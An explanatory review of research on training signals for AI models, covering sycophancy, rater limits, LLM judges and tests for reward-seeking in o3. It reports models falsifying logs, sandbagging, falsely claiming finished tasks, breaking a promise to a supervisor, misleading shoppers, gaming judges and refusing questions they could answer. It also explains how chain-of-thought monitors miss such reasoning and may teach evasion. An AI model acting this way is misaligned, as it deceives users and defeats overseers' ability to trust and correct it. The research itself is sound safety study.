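In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic did not significantly narrow or widen the gap. The economists suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, as a careful judge allows for the way a policy chooses its answers. Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, so users do not always give higher ratings to a chatbot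 that agrees with them more.

Raters' preferences for agreement also vary between groups. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons won by the less agreeable answer from the share won by the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. Much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A developer who trains on votes like those in Chatbot Arena may therefore get a reward model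 that favours agreement with such invalid claims, where agreement does the most harm.

Much sycophancy seems to arise before any rater's preferences enter training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program can verify, when OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

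These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used pairs of answers directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so the results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode. But they do make a model's sycophancy weaker evidence of a faulty reward, because the model may have been just as sycophantic before the reward was applied. A designer needs to measure the model before and after training on verdicts.

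The measurements are fragile. SycEval, one of the benchmarks Yang and colleagues used, challenges a model's answer with increasingly forceful rebuttals. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that it varies the timing and strength of the challenge at the same time. The audit also cites evidence that scores change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers seldom check automated scorers against human perception.

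Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A test without profiles may therefore underestimate how sycophantic a model is towards users it has information about.

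### What raters know about their own choices

A fluent explanation of a rating is weak evidence that the rater examined the answer, so asking raters to explain their ratings may not catch careless ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were as long as usual. This result doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary ratings are wrong.

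Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, may not reveal bad ratings. When Wu reversed 10% of the preference labels at random before training a reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores of the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

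### Giving raters more time and better tools

More time lets raters use evidence they already have. In the model of the programmer's hours, it raises γ, the precision of the judge's own check. The reading raters in the 2024 experiment used all their time, which suggests that the limit mattered, but longer limits were not tested. Extra time also helps only if what raters find with it affects the reward. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgments from evaluators with no time limit, yet the policy trained on it misled raters the most, because the reward model had no access to the passage.

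Search tools can give raters outside evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, some with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. They focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low and its verdicts were right about 60% of the time. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time.

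The benefit came from sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, where these raters' accuracy rose from 71% to 79%. Where the assistant was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the assistant was right, but significantly lowered it where the assistant was wrong. Raters given quotations still have to check the sentence themselves, while raters given a verdict are more likely to adopt the assistant's errors. If the assistant resembles the policy, the two may share those errors, and the rater's judgment is then no longer independent of the policy.

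*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) contains a larger comparison with the same pattern. Panels of raters answered 62.5% of questions correctly without help, and 61.7% and 64.5% with two kinds of AI assistance. But on questions the assisting model got wrong, their accuracy was about 36% without help and 21–22% with it. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. A designer should still report rater accuracy separately for the questions the assistant gets wrong, because an average can hide the loss of the corrections that human raters are there to make.

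AI assistance can work well when it directs people to a source they can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited passages in court filings raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24–34%. However, the reviewers were judging legal documents, and no model was rewarded for persuading them.

How much an aid helps also changes with the rater's experience. As raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The quotations then stopped helping, and raters did worse with the assistant's full output and confidence than with no help.

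Model-written critiques improve the rater's evidence in a different way, by pointing to a possible flaw that the rater can then examine. For example, a critique might name an input on which a program fails, and the rater can run the program on that input to check. The results so far are mixed. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' output, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues write that most research on such aids has not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people, the kind that training on approval would be expected to leave behind.

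### Feedback after the consequences

A rater who scores advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the score later. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before giving a rating, so the rating doesn't depend on the evaluator's own forecast.

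The main test used a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while this true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the true score rose.

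*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence in a shopping benchmark. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language became more common.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two trained chatbots and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

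| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though its customers did much better.

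During training, however, a language model both simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback in place of people. In a shop, the outcome is also easy to look up in a product table. For medical advice or a long software project, the simulator would have to predict consequences that may be years away. The simulator's errors don't depend on what the policy tells the user, so the policy gains nothing by raising false hopes. But if the simulator consistently overrates some course of action, the policy can still learn to recommend it.

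## Language models as judges

Developers usually use a language model as a judge because no answer key exists, and they hope the policy will learn what the judge knows. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs. Very little of the judges' knowledge carried over to new questions, but their doubts about certain kinds of question did.

They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". As in the Pennsylvania example, the reward was 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and 0.5 for abstaining. Each run used 750 questions from one of three public datasets and lasted 120 training steps, with a fairly heavy penalty (λ = 0.2) for moving away from the policy as it was before this stage. They tested the result on about 750 other questions.

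One judge was an answer key. Five were open models of roughly the same size as the policies, and they were given only the question and the policy's answer. In some runs the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. In others, one of the open models, Qwen3.5-9B, was also given the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built judges with errors they inserted by hand.

On PopQA, one of the datasets, the Qwen judge with a probability threshold of 0.5 accepted a third of one policy's wrong answers and half of the other's. Policies trained with the judge at this threshold rarely abstained. Telling the judge to say yes only when certain made little difference, so Yue and Vance raised the thresholds until a judge accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers, or the share that were correct according to the answer key (the "key-matched" setting).

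A judge that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones, however much it knows. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A, it rejects at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of all the answers rejects at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of the right ones, and its opinions determine which.

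### What a policy keeps from single verdicts

When a judge misjudged a single answer, the error had little effect on other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from its own policy 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorised answers that this judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The trained policies also learned little from the judge's correct verdicts. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and abstains where they agree least, as often as the trained policy abstains. On a scale of 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Policies trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above,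 both within the margin of error. In a question-by-question comparison, the judge's knowledge corrected about one extra answer in a hundred.

Training can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the policy can't consult the judge when it answers a new question. It can still use its own uncertainty, which it has learned to act on without drawing 32 samples, and any pattern it can recognise in a question or an answer, such as length. After training with one of the judges, OLMo, Llama answered the questions in one dataset in full sentences, and it got about a third of the questions it used to get wrong right.

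### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

A policy can also recognise the kind of question being asked. Seventeen of the PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the Qwen judge at the 35% setting rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance also asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states. After training, it said "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but still answered almost every question about present-day states.

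The judge gave the correct answer, "Rome", a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold at this setting was 0.98. Llama could also still name most of the capitals it had withheld. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

To establish the cause, they built a judge that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the more lenient key-matched setting, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals it knew when the judge accepted all twelve (0% to 13% across three runs), and 90% when the judge rejected all twelve (79% to 100% across three runs). The effect is far larger than the variation between runs. With a stricter judge copied from Mistral, the refusal rates were 31%, 85% and 97% when the judge rejected none, four and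 all of the twelve. The 31% suggests that a strict judge causes some refusals even when it accepts all twelve answers.

The reward explains the direction of the effect, because answering earns more than refusing only if the judge accepts more than half of such answers. At the 35% setting, the OLMo judge accepted 16% of Llama's right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day ones. A policy that could see only the kind of question would earn the most by refusing every question about former states and answering all the others. Llama refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of the others. But expected reward does not predict the size of the loss. When the judge rejected four of twelve answers, answering would still have earned more on average than refusing, yet Llama refused 85%. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based on expected reward did not explain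 the differences between judges.

A judge that usually rejects right answers of a recognisable kind makes a learnable mistake, in the terms of Friedl and colleagues' theorem. However, Llama did not learn this judge's opinions in detail. It refused 62% of the former capitals that the OLMo judge would have accepted, which looks more like a habit of refusing that kind of question than a precise model of the judge.

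The losses extended beyond former capitals. On 2,569 new questions, policies trained by the strict judges refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that Llama had answered correctly and almost unanimously before training. The figure was 42% for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

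The table gives Llama's results on PopQA. Reward is the training reward recalculated with the true answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column counts only capitals that Llama could name before training.

| Judge | Reward | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| Sonnet | 84.2 | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 18% | 1% | 0% |
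| Qwen judge, key-matched | 81.0 | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, 50% setting | 74.3 | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, 35% setting | 69.0 | under 1% | 61% | 98% |

Moving from the 0.5 threshold to the key-matched setting barely changes the reward and cuts the policy's errors to a third, but the policy now refuses 42% of the former capitals, with a range of 10% to 68% across single runs. The change looks like an improvement in the first three columns of figures because they don't include these refusals.

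The loss doesn't show up in the total number of refusals either. Per 100 new questions, policies trained by judges at the 35% setting withheld 25.5 answers they knew, while policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained at the same rate withheld 26.6. The judges changed which questions the policies refused. In the experiment with hand-set verdicts, the policies that gave up 90% of the former capitals abstained on 6% of ordinary test questions, while the policies that kept them abstained on 8%.

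### Longer answers and weaker penalties

These results come from small models and short answers, with two to six runs in most conditions. Three smaller policies showed the same pattern more weakly. Yue and Vance also considered open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any one category, so they had no pattern to test.

The penalty for drifting matters most for the finding that a wrong verdict on one question doesn't carry over to others. With the penalty, 8–17% of answers to new questions changed during training, compared with 22–94% without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%.

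*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used no such penalty when training small policies on multi-step arithmetic problems. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%, while the judge's acceptance of its answers rose from 57% to 91%. The policy had apparently learned a way of writing solutions that the judge accepted whether or not they were right. Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of this policy's wrong answers, compared with 86% for the 3-billion judge and 47% for the 7-billion judge. Size is a poor guide across families, since an OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 89%.

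A model can also overfit to its own judgment. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer arithmetic problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without extended reasoning. When the model could reason, it got 84% right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points because there were few wrong answers to accept. In a repetition with a larger model from another family, the gap widened in three of five runs.

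Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers may not expose this weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger model's scores. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the stronger model only slightly more than judges that did not, but the two kinds had very different effects on training. The stronger model's ratings of the policy eventually fell under the non-reasoning judges and rose under the reasoning judges, but the rise was partly because the policy had learned a kind of reply that misled both the judge and the stronger model. The same replies won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality if that judge shares the first one's weaknesses.

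### Juries and correlated errors

A jury of several models may not correct one judge's errors, because judges often reject the same right answers. Yue and Vance had five judges vote and set their thresholds so that the majority accepted 35% of answers. The jury still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former capitals, and the Qwen and Llama policies trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the ones they could answer before training. When one of the judges rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve capitals, but nobody has trained a policy with it.

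Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a jury contains. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of φ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven developers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. As in the finance models, the shared errors do not average out.

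The nine-judge majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although finding the best judge requires labelled examples. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The "right" label was the majority view of 100 people, so some errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences. But on a different task with fixed right answers, the nine judges were again worth only two votes.

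Juries do no better on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Choosing more accurate judges may not make them more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors.

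Training a policy to satisfy several judges at once can make them accept a larger share of its wrong answers. When Zhou trained a policy against three judges from different model families, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Giving the judge an answer to compare

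In Zhou's experiments, the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, but 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. In terms of the programming-task model, the judge's own answer is an independent check.

How well the check works depends on whether the judge can solve the problem itself. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, but on programming tasks the same procedure made a weaker judge slightly worse. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) likewise found that having the judge answer first improves its verdicts when its own answer is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

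If a developer has reference answers, the judge can compare responses against those instead. With a reference and the ordinary threshold of 0.5, policies trained with the Qwen judge refused none of the former capitals and earned more than policies trained with the answer key. But a reference does not make a very high threshold safe. At the 35% setting, the same judge led Llama to refuse about 73% of the former capitals.

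A judge may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and told 13 models to grade by the reference alone. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy in following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Models often rejected answers that matched the reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own belief, so some judges ignore a reference when they most need correcting. Many of the replacements were absurd, and judges might more readily accept a reference that is surprising but true. A designer can check this by testing whether the judge, when shown the reference, accepts the right answer to questions it otherwise gets wrong.

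*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges relying on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and rejected 66 that were right, mostly because the references left out valid answers. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch needs a separate check of the facts. An answer key's false rejections can do as much harm as a judge's. On one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the key rejected more than a third of the right answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended with a policy that answered "I don't know" to every question.

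For open-ended tasks, where a reference is one good answer among many, simply adding it to the judge's prompt helps modestly. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) recommends telling the judge how to use the reference, for example by asking which of two answers is closer to it in quality and content.

### Rewarding the policy's own majority answer

If a judge's knowledge adds so little on new questions, a developer who only wants to teach abstention may not need a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This is related to peer prediction, which pays people based on how their reports relate to other people's.

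This reward did only 0.2 points worse than the real answer key, averaged over two policies and three datasets. After training, Qwen refused 9% of the questions about former capitals it had known, and Llama refused 11%. The method needs one round of 24,000 short samples, whereas a judge issues up to 30,720 verdicts in every run.

It failed in one of the six combinations, where Qwen was overconfident. On that dataset, Qwen's majority answers reached 50% accuracy only when about 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a cut-off of 20 rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right. The policy learned to answer nearly everything and scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 closed the gap. The developer therefore needs some labelled questions to find out how much agreement makes an answer reliable.

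The method cannot correct a consistent misconception. A policy that answered "Philadelphia" in all 32 samples would earn the full reward for repeating the mistake. Sonnet and the judge with references scored 2.0 and 3.1 points higher on average, so better judges still have some value where a developer can afford them.

### Setting the threshold and checking verdicts by kind

A designer who does use a judge can start by calculating 1 − A/ρ, the minimum share of right answers that the judge must reject at a given threshold, where A is the share of all answers it accepts and ρ is the share that are right. In Yue and Vance's runs, no loss of former capitals appeared where this minimum was below 5%, and every clear loss occurred where it was at least 22%. Estimating ρ takes a labelled sample. Matching the judge's acceptance rate to a string-matching key's is not a safe substitute, because the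 key accepted only 64% of Llama's PopQA answers when 83% were right, so a judge matched to it had to reject at least 23% of the right ones.

The best threshold also depends on how often the policy is right. On PopQA, 65% of Qwen's answers were right, and the 50% setting earned it the highest reward with all four judges tested. For Llama, which was right more often, no stricter setting clearly beat the 0.5 threshold. Another option is to keep the lenient threshold and increase the reward for "I don't know". Raising that reward to 0.85 avoided the extra loss of former capitals, but the Qwen policy still gave twice as many wrong answers with the Qwen judge as with the answer key.

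Before training, the designer can check without any labels whether the judge doubts answers to whole categories of question. The designer collects the answers on which at least 31 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agree, then counts how many the judge rejects in each category. In this experiment, about nine in ten of the collected answers were right. At the 35% setting, the judges rejected 75% of the collected answers about former states, compared with 39–46% of all the collected answers.

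The categories have to be narrow enough to show where the doubts lie. Capital questions as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten kinds because most concerned familiar countries, so the total hid the doubt about former states. The count also predicted losses poorly at the key-matched setting, where its rank correlation with later refusals was only 0.14. The designer should therefore repeat the check after training by counting, in each category, refusals on questions the policy answered correctly before training. Blocking "I don't know" on those questions then shows whether the policy can still give the correct answers.

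## Testing whether a model follows its judge's preferences

Llama's refusals looked more like a habit than like reward-seeking, in which a model's answers follow its beliefs about the judge. Researchers have looked for reward-seeking by reading models' written reasoning, by observing how models react to hints about the reward, and by training copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the judge. Training copies takes the most work but comes closest to showing what causes the behaviour, while written reasoning is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest.

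### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined these chains in OpenAI's o3. It compared checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from reinforcement learning used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training.

They were looking for metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in its prompt. In one test, the instructions forbade the model to use code for intermediate calculations, and the model reasoned that somebody might see that it had used code. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, which means recognizing that a prompt is a test of alignment. A model can metagame without deciding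 whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and it can be wrong about what earns reward.

Over this stage, the share of alignment-test responses in which the model wrote that it was taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

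In another test, researchers told the model in the prompt that a high score would block its deployment, and by several definitions, its evaluation awareness rose during training. When they told it instead that a low score would block deployment, they saw no such rise.

The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also gone through safety training. "Misaligned" means the model did what the test was designed to catch.

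| Test | Metagaming: late checkpoint | Metagaming: released o3 | Misaligned: late checkpoint | Misaligned: released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The second row looks like a success, but a monitor that reads chains of thought can only observe a product:

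observed rate = (how often the model considers the judge) × (how often it writes this down when it does)

The observed rate fell by a factor of 20, perhaps because the released model reasons about its judge less often, or perhaps because it does so as often as before but mentions it less. The fall in falsified logs does not show which explanation is right, because a policy that models its judge would also stop falsifying logs once it predicted that the judge would reward honesty. Schoen and Nitishinskaya leave the question open and warn that training a model directly against such reasoning may teach it to avoid detection, so that it mentions the judge less often without reasoning about it any less.

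A monitor can also miss reasoning that the model writes out. Late in training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it, and the researchers found these uses only after extensive manual reading. Confirmed cases were rare in ordinary use, at about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures are not comparable because the samples came from different models.

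Even a complete record of a model's reasoning would not show whether the model acted on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two o3 checkpoints tests designed to draw out actions aimed at the judge. The checkpoints took such actions in 39–42% of responses but wrote about what the judge wanted in only 30–32%, so in at least 7% of responses they acted on the judge's preference without mentioning it. Other responses discussed the preference at length and then went against it.

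### Putting the reward in the prompt

A more direct method is to change what the prompt reveals about the reward and see whether the answer changes to match. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the user asks for an even number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt indicates a reward for odd ones. A late checkpoint from o3's capability training gave an odd number more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3.

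Over training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but it ignored the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", which suggests it wasn't responding to just any conspicuous field. Rewording the instructions considerably changed how often the model followed the hint, but the late checkpoint still followed it most often. It also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read, after decoding it step by step in its reasoning.

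To test whether the model had misunderstood what the user wanted, the experimenters told it that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, more and more emphatically, that they did not want it to follow the hint. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it.

Threatening to check responses also had a limited effect. The experimenters added a notice that a certain percentage of responses would be checked against the user's instructions. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to the percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. Some responses still followed the hint when the notice promised that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some of these, the model had concluded that the notice was a bluff, so a designer who announces random checks cannot assume that the model believes the announcement.

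Højmark and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment using short Python tasks. Each prompt included a statement that the judge rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the alternative. Each prompt also had a matching version with the preferences swapped. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the style the judge supposedly rewarded, regardless of where the statement appeared in the prompt.

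The size of the shift was much less stable. When the statement was in the user's message, the shift rose from 56 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one in the contest between judge and users, but fell from 50 to 48 in the contest between judge and leadership. When the statement was in a system or developer message, the early checkpoint shifted more. GPT-5.5, a later model that had gone through safety training, shifted towards the judge by 19 and 40 points in the two contests, but shifted away by 9 and 5 points when the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden task.

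Some chains of thought suggest why. The models wrote that the conflict between judge and users might be a trap, and a few chose against the judge for that reason. When not instructed to consider the stated preferences, the models often ignored them and just wrote the code. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would make its shifts smaller whether or not it was disposed to follow the judge.

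Højmark and colleagues conclude that statements in the prompt can detect reward-seeking but cannot rank models by it. They reject the ranking partly because it contradicts their expectation that reward-seeking grows during training. That argument would be circular on its own. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because adding a line to the prompt should not change the sign of a measure of a stable disposition.

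### Training two copies with opposite beliefs

If the model already believes something about its judge before the test begins, the prompt need not contain anything suspicious. Højmark and colleagues create such beliefs by synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbook passages, that treat a claim as true. The researchers then train the model under test to predict this text, just as it first learned from ordinary text. They use about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents describe what the judge rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, since a model trained on such examples could imitate the behaviour without any regard for reward.

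Most of the claims concern trivial matters of style. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension, and both are correct. Suppose a model starts writing more comprehensions after training on documents in which the judge rewards them. It may be following the judge's preference, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers call the second possibility belief transfer, and it ruined their first attempts. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned of a fictional EU law favouring comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

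The solution is to give the judge and some other party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the judge rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the grader gap as follows ("grader" is their word for the judge):

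grader gap = R(judge wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(judge wants not-f, other party wants f)

R is the rate at which a copy's answers show the feature f, here the use of comprehensions. The table gives R for three invented policies.

| Disposition | Copy 1: judge wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy 2: judge wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
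| Habit of writing comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Follows the judge | 80% | 35% | +45 |
| Follows users | 35% | 80% | −45 |

With copy 1 alone, nobody could tell the habit from obedience to the judge.

For its main results, the paper uses log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), instead of plain rates. A policy that already writes comprehensions 90% of the time can rise by at most 10 points, however strongly it follows the judge's preferences. On the log-odds scale, the gap between 90% and 98% is 1.7, while the gap between 46% and 54%, also 8 points, is only 0.3. The judge-following policy in the table has a gap of 2.0 on this scale.

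A gap of zero could mean that the two parties influence the copies equally, or that the copies fail to recall the documents during a task. A positive gap shows only that the judge has more influence than the particular party in the documents. An untested influence, such as the developer's written guidelines for the model, might be stronger than both.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training. The parties were the judge, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it when writing code. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 coding tests and averaged the results.

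The gaps between the judge and each of the other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The table shows the probability, given the data, that each gap grew.

| Pair | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Judge and users | 1.000 |
| Judge and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Judge and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
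| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

These figures measure how likely it is that a gap grew, not how much it grew. The gap between users and EU law, which doesn't involve the judge, probably grew too (0.980), but by much less. Results also differed between tests. On short Python tasks, all three gaps involving the judge almost certainly grew, but on a test that combines coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between judge and users probably shrank (0.171).

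The probabilities also understate the uncertainty, because they account only for the limited number of responses. Each copy came from a single fine-tuning run, and all four checkpoints came from one training run of one model. The researchers repeated one fine-tuning five times, on a smaller model and with an earlier recipe, and the rates of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. Any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

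The choice between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the judge rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. In the test, a model can finish a coding task only with a certain editing tool, but to get the access rights it needs, it must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

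| Checkpoint | Judge rewards finishing the task | Judge rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

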